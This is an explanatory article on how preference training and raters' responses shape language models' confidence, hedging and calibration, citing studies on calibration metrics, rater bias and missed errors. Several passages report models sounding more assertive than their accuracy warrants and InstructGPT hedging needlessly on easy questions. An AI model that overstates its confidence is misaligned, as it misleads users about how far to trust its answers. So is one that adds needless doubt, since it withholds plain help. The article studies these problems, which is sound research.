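# How user feedback and preferences shape calibration and hedging in language model outputs

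## Calibration, hedging and training on human preferences

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions. Readers take from an answer both its content and a sense of how far to trust it. An assistant can state the same fact flatly, put "I think" before it, or attach a percentage. Since people mostly ask about things they don't already know, they often rely on these cues to decide whether to check an answer or act on it.

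Part of the further training uses human judgement. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more common. But people can respond to how sure an answer sounds as well as to whether it is right. A confident tone in the finished model may therefore reflect its accuracy or people's preference for confident answers. Telling these apart requires a way to measure confidence against accuracy and fairly exact knowledge of the training.

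### Measuring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. In the 90% group, 35 answers are correct, which is 70%, so the gap is 0.20. In the 60% group, 30 are correct, which is 60%, so the gap is zero. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. All of that error comes from overconfidence, but underconfidence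 of the same size would produce the same figure.

A model can get a low calibration error without giving useful confidence scores. The model in the example got 65 out of 100 answers right. If it gave every answer 65% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always gives 70% confidence.

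The flat 65% lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measures it as the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. (Papers call this measure AUC or AUROC, and psychologists speak of metacognitive sensitivity.) Discrimination can be perfect even when calibration is terrible. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes someone whose ratings always separate right from wrong, but who puts 99% on the wrong answers. Those ratings would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value, though someone who knew the habit could still use them.

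The Brier score, which the American weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Statisticians call the Brier score proper because a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true chance of being right.

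Here are the 100 answers again, with three ways of attaching confidence to them:

| Confidence attached | Calibration error | Discrimination (ties count half) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as in the example | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 65% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |

Lowering 90% to 70% removes the calibration error but does not change discrimination, because the answers keep the same order. The uninformative 65% has a better Brier score than the original. The original could tell right from wrong only slightly better than chance, and its overconfidence worsened the score more than that slight ability improved it.

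These measures require answers that can be marked right or wrong and a single confidence figure for each, so most of the evidence comes from short factual questions, and much less from the long advisory answers that people often ask for. The calibration error also depends on how the researcher groups the answers. Developers have largely stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration. The earlier GPT-4 report did, and it showed that training after the first stage can harm calibration.

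### Three places to read a model's confidence

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. This mean is called the token probability, and users of a chat assistant normally don't see it.

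Verbalised confidence is a confidence level that the model includes in its output, usually as a number, as in "I am 80% sure". The model generates this figure by the same process as the rest of the sentence, so it is not a readout of the token probability. Training that changes which sentences the model tends to produce can therefore change the figure without changing the model's underlying knowledge.

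Then there is wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, illustrate it with one question, the capital of Mauritania, and three replies:

- "It's Nouakchott." This is a plain statement.
- "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." The opening words are a booster, wording that expresses certainty.
- "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." The opening words are a hedge, wording that expresses uncertainty.

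Zhou and colleagues call boosters "strengtheners" and hedges "weakeners", and they catalogued 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners in the output of nine models. Other researchers use shorter word lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" among its hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" among its boosters. It skips a match that comes right after a negation, so "not clearly" doesn't count as certainty. The boundaries between categories are somewhat blurry, since an expression like "I'm 100% certain" is a booster that also contains a number.

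A model's token probabilities, stated confidence and wording often imply different levels of confidence in the same answer. A token probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular string of words after a particular prompt, not how likely a claim is to be true. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much the prompt matters. The study took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had asked the model for a guess and a probability. The same answers looked mostly underconfident by the first measurement and overconfident by the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt also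 reversed whether the token probability or the stated number was better calibrated. The five models were small by current standards, but the shift also appeared in four larger ones. A claim that some kind of training has damaged a model's calibration therefore means little unless the reader knows which form of confidence the researchers measured and after what prompt.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether models use hedges such as "perhaps" consistently, even if they use them differently from people. The study estimated a model's internal confidence by drawing many answers to the same question and checking how often the others contradicted a given answer. It then averaged that confidence for each hedge, across 13 models and 11 datasets. For OpenAI's GPT-5, predictions of internal confidence from the hedge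 were off by 0.11 on average within one kind of task and by 0.26 when applied to another. Most models seemed to rank their expressions in a consistent order, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The presence of a hedge therefore probably carries some information about these models' internal confidence, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" seems to add little.

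A hedging phrase has no single agreed confidence value. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which tries to match wording to confidence, models each phrase as a distribution of confidence scores.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

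This further training is called post-training, and its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the original form of preference training. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

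1. **Example answers.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Choices between answers.** For some 33,000 prompts, a rater saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them. A ranking of four yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser; a ranking of nine yields 36.
3. **A reward model.** A second language model learned from those pairs to give any answer a score, higher for the kind of answer that raters preferred.
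4. **Optimisation.** The main model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. No person rated anything at this stage.

The reward model is there because people are slow and expensive. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning needs a reward for what the model writes, and a trained stand-in keeps the demand for human input down. But it is a stand-in. Its scores rest on the answers that raters happened to see, and a model that drifts far from those can collect high scores for text that nobody would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drift:

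reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives its answer, p_start is the probability that the starting model gives the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the answer keeps its full score. If training has made the answer ten times as probable, its score falls by about 2.3 × β. The penalty limits how far the model can move from the starting model, but it applies equally whether the answers get better or merely sound better.

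Developers now often repeat the cycle of collecting choices and optimising the model several times, using fresh answers each time, and some use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of the textbook, describes preference training as one part of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. In that division, preference training mostly shapes style, which on the face of it includes hedges and boosters.

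### Who the raters are and what a choice records

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate outputs for InstructGPT, recruiting them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI and selecting them with a screening test. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money, most comparisons went to a single rater. Roughly one in four recorded preferences might therefore have been different with another rater. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no agreement figures, so it is hard to know whether agreement was higher or lower in later projects.

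Harder tasks require annotators with more education. Fifty-six contractors supplied the data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions. They usually had at least an undergraduate degree, but that did not mean they were trained in the subject of each answer. Specialists matter most in fields such as mathematics and programming, and Lambert reports that developers have to book this work weeks ahead.

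Product users also act as raters when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers. Some companies train on this feedback, while others use it only to compare models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) treats side-by-side choices as training data.

Increasingly, the rater is a language model, or AI judge, instead of a person. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. The leading developers have not made public how they mix the two.

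Preference data records little more than which answer was chosen. Suppose a rater compares two answers about the capital of Mauritania, "It's Nouakchott" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", and picks the first. The dataset gains the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reason. A rater who knew the capital may have marked down the needless doubt, while one who didn't may have found the plain answer more convincing or liked that it was shorter. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser. If both answers had named the wrong city, the rater who didn't know the capital would presumably still have picked the plain one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common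 errors in preference data.

It is also unclear what a rater's choice represents. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for raters: they can extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, give evidence about some fact, or decide with authority on behalf of the public. Each role gives a rater a different basis for judging a hedge. Someone extending the developer's judgement needs to know the developer's policy on hedging, and someone giving evidence needs to know whether the answer is right, but a representative of the public could reasonably just report which answer they would rather read. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that raters always have a preference to report, because people readily make up an opinion when asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on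 whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements were about values, where opinions are probably less firm than on matters of fact.

Instructions also influence raters' choices, and not always towards confidence. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility (openness about the limits of one's knowledge), and InstructGPT then hedged on easy questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the unknowns, including what the pumpkin is made of. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that raters had tended to reward hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

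## What raters reward: confident wording, plain statements and hedges

InstructGPT's raters may have rewarded hedges, but public preference data from other projects mostly show a mild preference for answers that sound more confident. The causes of this preference are hard to establish, because hedged answers may lose simply because they are worse.

### Counting hedges and boosters

Zhou and colleagues used their catalogue of hedges and boosters to search four datasets. All four had gone into an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build a chat assistant. One dataset holds comparisons of WebGPT's answers, another holds comparisons of summaries, and a third comes from Anthropic's work on helpful and harmless replies. The last is a synthetic set of instructions and replies, so some of its "choices" may not have come from people. The search produced these shares:

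| | Texts that won their comparison | Texts that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain a booster | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Boosters, like hedges, were slightly more common among the losers, although Zhou and colleagues had expected more boosters among the winners. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the figures imply that a text with a hedge won about 47% of the time and a text with a booster about 48%.

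In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain texts to texts with boosters, and preferred both to texts with hedges. Texts with hedges won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with boosters. Plain texts won 9% more often than texts with boosters.

These gaps don't form a consistent scale. If plain texts beat boosted ones by 9% and boosted ones beat hedged ones by 8%, plain texts should beat hedged ones by much more than 9%. The comparisons probably draw on different questions and models, and pairs with a hedge on one side and a booster on the other must be rare, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The count also doesn't reflect whether a text was correct, and a hedge in a summary may repeat one in the original.

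### Comparing whole answers

A word search misses doubt that a model expresses in an unusual way. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read both answers in a pair and mark which one showed more of a given trait. Gemini could also mark both answers or neither. They tested 40 traits, including "makes more confident statements" and "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more", and then compared Gemini's marks with the choices people had made.

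The comparison uses two shares. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked out one answer as showing more of the trait. Agreement is the share of those pairs, leaving out ties, in which the person had preferred the same answer. From these come two scores:

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

strength = kappa × relevance

Kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if people always chose the answer with more of the trait, −1 if they never did, and 0 if they chose it half the time. Multiplying kappa by relevance, the share of pairs in which the annotator saw a difference in the trait, keeps rare traits from ranking highest. In one dataset, for example, offensiveness had a kappa of 0.74, but the annotator saw a difference in only 70 of 10,000 pairs.

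That dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Findeis and colleagues sampled 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. The annotator saw a difference in admitting limits or uncertainty in 27% of the pairs, and kappa was −0.18. The answer that admitted more uncertainty therefore won about 41% of those pairs, since (−0.18 + 1) / 2 = 0.41. The strength is −0.18 × 0.27, or about −0.05.

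They ran the same analysis on two other datasets. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, with raters from a wide range of backgrounds. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each with four human judgements. The last column below converts kappa into a win rate, as in the example.

| Trait | Dataset | Relevance | Kappa | Strength | Win rate of the answer with more of it |
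|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more confident statements | Chatbot Arena | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 61.5% |
| | PRISM | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 61% |
| | MultiPref | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 64.5% |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | Chatbot Arena | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.05 | 41% |
| | PRISM | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 48% |
| | MultiPref | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 53% |

The preference for the more confident answer is steady across the three datasets, and its kappa varies less between them than that of any other of the 40 traits. MultiPref has the lowest strength only because the annotator marked a difference in confidence in fewer of its pairs. In those pairs, the confident answer won slightly more often than in the other datasets. On Chatbot Arena, greater confidence predicted a win about as well as tidier formatting did.

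Chatbot Arena was the only dataset where admitting uncertainty clearly hurt an answer. In PRISM the effect was close to zero, and in MultiPref answers that admitted uncertainty did slightly better than their rivals. An answer can state firmly what is known and also admit what isn't, so the two traits are not exact opposites.

The preference for confidence is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that boosters lose to plain statements. The annotator only compares two answers, so a plain answer counts as more confident when the other is hedged. Much of the preference for confidence could therefore be a preference for plain statements over hedged ones.

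Refusals may explain some of the difference between the datasets. An answer that refused more than its rival won only about 12% of the time on Chatbot Arena, about a third of the time in PRISM and 59% of the time in MultiPref. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from tests of harmful requests, where a refusal may be the right response. The datasets fall in the same order for admissions of uncertainty. An answer like "As an AI, I can't advise on that" both admits a limit and declines to help, so the annotator may well mark it for both traits. Some of the apparent penalty for uncertainty therefore probably comes from raters marking down answers that didn't help.

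Findeis and colleagues chose their traits in advance, partly from earlier reports of what raters like. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derived the traits from the data instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes each text as a short list of features, and looked for the features that predict people's choices. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, covers six widely studied datasets. Five to ten features accounted for much of the predictable part of people's choices. The preferences they found included a dislike of uncertainty, which they had not specified in advance.

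### Whether confident answers are simply better

All of these results are correlations. Findeis and colleagues call a trait "encouraged" if people tended to choose answers with more of it, whatever their reasons. People chose the answer that the annotator marked as more factually correct 67.5% of the time on Chatbot Arena and about 75% of the time in the other two datasets, which is more often than they chose the more confident answer. The annotator tended to mark the same answer as both more confident and more correct. A rater who cared only about correctness, and could recognise it, would therefore still choose the more confident answer more than half the time.

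Independent evidence suggests that hedged answers are less accurate on average. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions with four options, 53% of the answers with boosters were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. The boosted answers were far less reliable than they sounded, but a rater who knew nothing about the subject would still have done better by picking them over the hedged ones.

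The annotator's marks are also an imprecise measure of confidence. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena pairs by hand. Where both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with an average of 88% across the ten traits they labelled. AI annotators disagree too. Findeis and colleagues had two of them score how much more confident the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat were than those from the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a strength of −0.12, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.44.

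The choice of annotator also affects the estimate of what raters reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, a sample of 1,000 MultiPref pairs gave a strength of 0.21 for confidence, compared with the 0.06 in the table, which came from Gemini. The larger figure uses only expert raters' choices, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Both figures are positive, so raters probably do reward confidence, though it is unclear how strongly.

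To separate the effect of wording from that of quality, a researcher has to keep an answer's content fixed and change only how sure it sounds. Better statistical analysis of raters' existing choices can only partly separate the two.

### Confidence as a substitute for checking

Raters often can't tell which of two answers is right, so they may treat a confident tone as evidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

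In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The second and third experiments showed that confidence raised the students' estimate of how much an adviser knew. In the third, it also raised their estimate of how many calls the adviser had got right, meaning that the adviser expected a rise and the stock did rise. Both impressions were linked to the students' preferences.

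On this account, people reward confidence as a sign of quality rather than for its own sake. This is reasonable, since confident answers are often better. But confidence should no longer sway a rater who can check the answer directly.

*Feedback Forensics* can't test that prediction, but an experiment in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes close to doing so. The study took GPT-4's and Microsoft's Bing chatbot's answers to general-knowledge questions and prepared three versions of each: one plain, one with a booster and one with a hedge. The changes in wording didn't alter what the answer claimed. One hedged version opened with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named a character in a television series.

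The study is mainly about AI judges, but nine people also took part. Three of them each judged 100 answers in the plain version, three judged the boosted versions and three judged the hedged ones. All nine had a reference answer and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones, a difference of one judgement out of 300.

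People with a reference answer seem to have largely ignored hedges, unlike most of the AI judges in the same study. A bias against hedges would have led them to reject more wrong answers as well as more right ones, which would have partly hidden the bias in their overall accuracy. But about 85% of the answers in the full collection were correct, so they would mostly have rejected correct answers, and their accuracy would still have dropped. They agreed with one another slightly less about hedged answers, with an average kappa of 0.68 compared with 0.79 for plain ones.

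The result fits the confidence heuristic but doesn't establish it. Everyone in the experiment had a reference when judging the answers, so the experiment didn't measure how much the reference helped. Crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive text, which suggests that a reference would matter, but testing this directly requires comparing judgments made with and without one. The nine people also judged correctness, whereas raters of preference data usually say which answer they prefer. Someone who knows that a plain answer and a hedged one are both right may still prefer the plain one.

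Research on how people form preferences also suggests that wording matters most when raters are unsure. Ghafouri and colleagues write that people who form an opinion only when asked tend to base it on whatever is salient at that moment. For example, people choose differently between treatments depending on whether they read about a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same. Ghafouri and colleagues expect choices to be more dependable when one answer is clearly better than the other. By the same reasoning, a hedge should affect ratings most when two answers are close in quality or the rater can't see the difference between them, because confidence is then one of the few things left to compare.

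### Which expressions of uncertainty people accept

Experiments on human advisers suggest that people dislike only some expressions of uncertainty, so an honest statement of doubt may not always make an answer less popular. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event and made their own forecast. In most studies they then rated the quality of the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

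Advisers who said they were "not sure" got lower ratings than confident ones, as earlier research had found. But participants did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, stating a numerical probability or calling one event "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's summary of the research, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, mentions one exception: participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

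How an adviser comes across depends on what the uncertainty seems to be about. "I'm not sure" makes the adviser look ignorant, because it is a comment on their own knowledge and suggests that someone else might know better. "There's a 70% chance that the home team wins" doesn't have this effect, because it describes the game, and a person might have to know a good deal about the teams to say it.

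This helps explain why people dislike "not sure" without giving up the confidence heuristic, since in both cases they are judging how much the adviser knows. Some conflict remains, because the advisers in Price and Stone's experiments also gave probabilities, and the students leaned towards the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Perhaps an adviser who claims certainty about an unpredictable event looks careless, while one who says 90% where another says 65% looks better informed. Neither set of experiments tests this directly.

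Later experiments looked at whether people follow uncertain advice, which is a tougher test than whether they approve of it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical forecasts with or without a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. Participants then chose between the adviser's forecast and their own. In all but one of the studies in the paper, they were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. So, at least for numerical estimates, stating uncertainty precisely need not make advice less persuasive.

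A chat assistant can't always use this kind of uncertainty. The experiments used forecasts, and nobody can know for certain who will win a game or where a share price will end up. The capital of Mauritania is a settled fact, so "I'm 70% sure it's Nouakchott" can only describe the limits of the assistant's knowledge. Despite the number, that is closer to "not sure" than to a forecast. The findings on forecasts apply best to questions about the future, rough estimates and subjects on which the evidence is mixed. The PRISM results fit this pattern, since admitting uncertainty barely lowered an answer's ratings in conversations about contested topics. People may be less forgiving of uncertainty in answers to the short factual questions that supply most of the evidence on calibration.

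Some people also treat moderate confidence as a sign of expertise. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, across subjects including financial advice, product performance and sports results. This is hard to reconcile with one of Price and Stone's results, which suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Being reflective and enjoying thought are different traits, but it is odd that they should have opposite effects, and it remains unclear which raters are most prone to the confidence heuristic.

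The same research found that advisers who made several predictions could appear more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided they also varied it more. This makes sense, because someone who is sure about one game and doubtful about the next seems able to tell easy cases from hard ones. A calibrated assistant should vary its confidence in the same way, making plain statements where it is reliable and hedging elsewhere.

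Raters of preference data rarely see how a model's hedging varies across questions. They usually compare two answers to one question and then move on to another question, often with answers from different models. A hedge can therefore look like ignorance to them, even if it would look discerning in a series of the model's answers.

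## How expert and non-expert raters differ

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. If so, raters who know the subject should rely on tone less, and some evidence suggests that they do. But most of that evidence comes from studies that define "expert" loosely, and knowing a subject can also give raters new reasons to dislike a hedge.

### Three effects of expertise

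Raters who know a subject can more easily spot errors, so they can reject a wrong answer even if it sounds confident. They can also better tell whether a hedge is justified. For example, a doctor who knows that trials of a drug had conflicting results may prefer an answer that reflects this uncertainty. Similarly, a rater who knows the capital of Mauritania can recognise that the "maybe" in "maybe it's Nouakchott" is needless.

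Spotting errors and valuing justified hedges should weaken the preference for confident wording, but disliking needless hedges should strengthen it. Suppose a rater has to choose between a plain and a hedged version of the same answer:

| The answer | A rater who can't check it | A rater who knows the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Right, on a settled point | Leans towards the plain version | Prefers the plain version, perhaps strongly |
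| A fair guess, on an open question | Leans towards the plain version | Prefers the hedged version |
| Wrong | Leans towards the plain version | Dislikes both, but may find the hedged version less misleading |

These effects can cancel out in an average over many questions. In a made-up example, non-experts pick the plain version 60% of the time, whatever the question. Experts pick it 80% of the time when the answer is right and the point is settled, and 20% of the time otherwise. If 70% of the answers are right and settled, experts pick the plain version in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of all pairs, almost the same as non-experts. But the experts' choices could teach a model to hedge on some questions and not on others, while the non-experts' choices would only teach it to hedge less.

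### Missed errors in assertive answers

Most of the research concerns raters' ability to spot errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments with crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay.

In the first, the texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual error, repetition or the refusal of a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request lowered it much less.

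The regression may give factual errors less weight than refusals because the workers missed many of the errors, rather than because people care more about getting an answer than about whether it is true. Refusals are easy to see, and the workers' agreement about them was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for factual errors. If both the people marking errors and the people scoring quality overlooked many factual errors, the regression would give those errors a low weight even if everyone cared about the truth.

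The second experiment supports that explanation. Hosking and colleagues added instructions to the models' prompts, such as to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if they didn't know the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew it very well. Crowdworkers, who never saw these instructions, again marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The cautious prompt raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the main results exclude refusals.

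A prompt like this can also change how many errors a model makes. The three researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style prompt | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
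| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains their low error rate. Crowdworkers seem to have treated a cautious tone as a sign of error, or an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

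Crowdworkers also missed more misstatements of the material in the request when answers were assertive than when they were cautious. They marked 8.5% of the cautious answers and 2.6% of the assertive ones as misstating it, while the researchers marked 14.6% and 19.3%. Raters can catch such errors by comparing the answer with the request, without knowing the subject, so at least some of the missed errors came from inattention. Language style mattered less when it was unrelated to confidence. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers in simple words and 4.4% of answers in technical ones.

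The study has weaknesses as evidence about expertise. Hosking and colleagues call their own judgements "expert" in quotation marks, and they were not specialists in everything the answers covered. They had designed the prompts, knew what they expected to find and could presumably recognise an assertive answer. The sample was also small, at about 60 answers for each of five prompts and fewer without the refusals, so 24.6% is probably 14 wrong answers and 12.5% is probably 6. The difference between the researchers' figures for the two styles could easily be due to chance.

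The error rate that crowdworkers reported was more than two thirds lower for assertive answers than for cautious ones. For that to be accurate, the assertive answers would need to contain far fewer errors, and the researchers found no sign of this. The experiment can't show whether the researchers caught more errors because they knew more or because they took longer and had a stake in the result.

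Assertive answers also got better overall scores. A third group of workers rated how assertive each answer was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with other workers' quality scores. That is strong, but the instructions asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Hosking and colleagues also say that the direction of the link is unclear. At a similar quality score, Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, and Hosking and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

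### Errors that anyone could catch

A second study used outside experts instead of its own authors. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some were correct, some had spelling or grammar mistakes, and some had factual errors of varying severity. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand and corrected any that didn't fit the plan.

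The major errors were blatant. One answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of binge-watching and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Minor errors were details such as an invented name or a wrong number.

A group of 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 comparisons, picking the better of two answers or calling a tie. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 of these comparisons. To count as an expert, a person needed at least a master's degree, in any subject, from an English-speaking country.

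Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that starts every competitor at the same level and raises or lowers its rating after each result. If one kind of answer has a rating *d* points above another's, its expected share of the wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The last column on each side of this table converts the ratings into that share:

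| Length | Crowd: correct answer | Crowd: major errors | Crowd: correct answer's share | Experts: correct answer | Experts: major errors | Experts: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 words | 1091 | 1025 | 59% | 1162 | 892 | 83% |
| About 50 words | 970 | 937 | 55% | 1029 | 832 | 76% |

Crowdworkers preferred correct answers only slightly. They rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, by 1025 to 970, whereas experts rated the short correct ones much higher. All the raters tended to prefer longer answers, but experts did so least. On the comparisons that both groups judged, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.08).

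Asking crowdworkers directly about accuracy did not help them find the errors. Wu and Aji collected separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language to test whether crowdworkers had noticed the errors but cared more about something else, such as detail. On accuracy alone, short answers with major errors scored 955 points and short correct ones 963, which under the Elo formula means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time.

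People don't need a degree to doubt the advice about ten cups of coffee, so the experts' advantage here must come mostly from careful reading or general education. That advantage shrank when an error was hard to see, such as an invented name, which usually looks real until someone searches for it. The experts gave long answers with a single minor error 1137 points, only 25 fewer than the fully correct ones, so they would pick the correct answer over the flawed one about 54% of the time.

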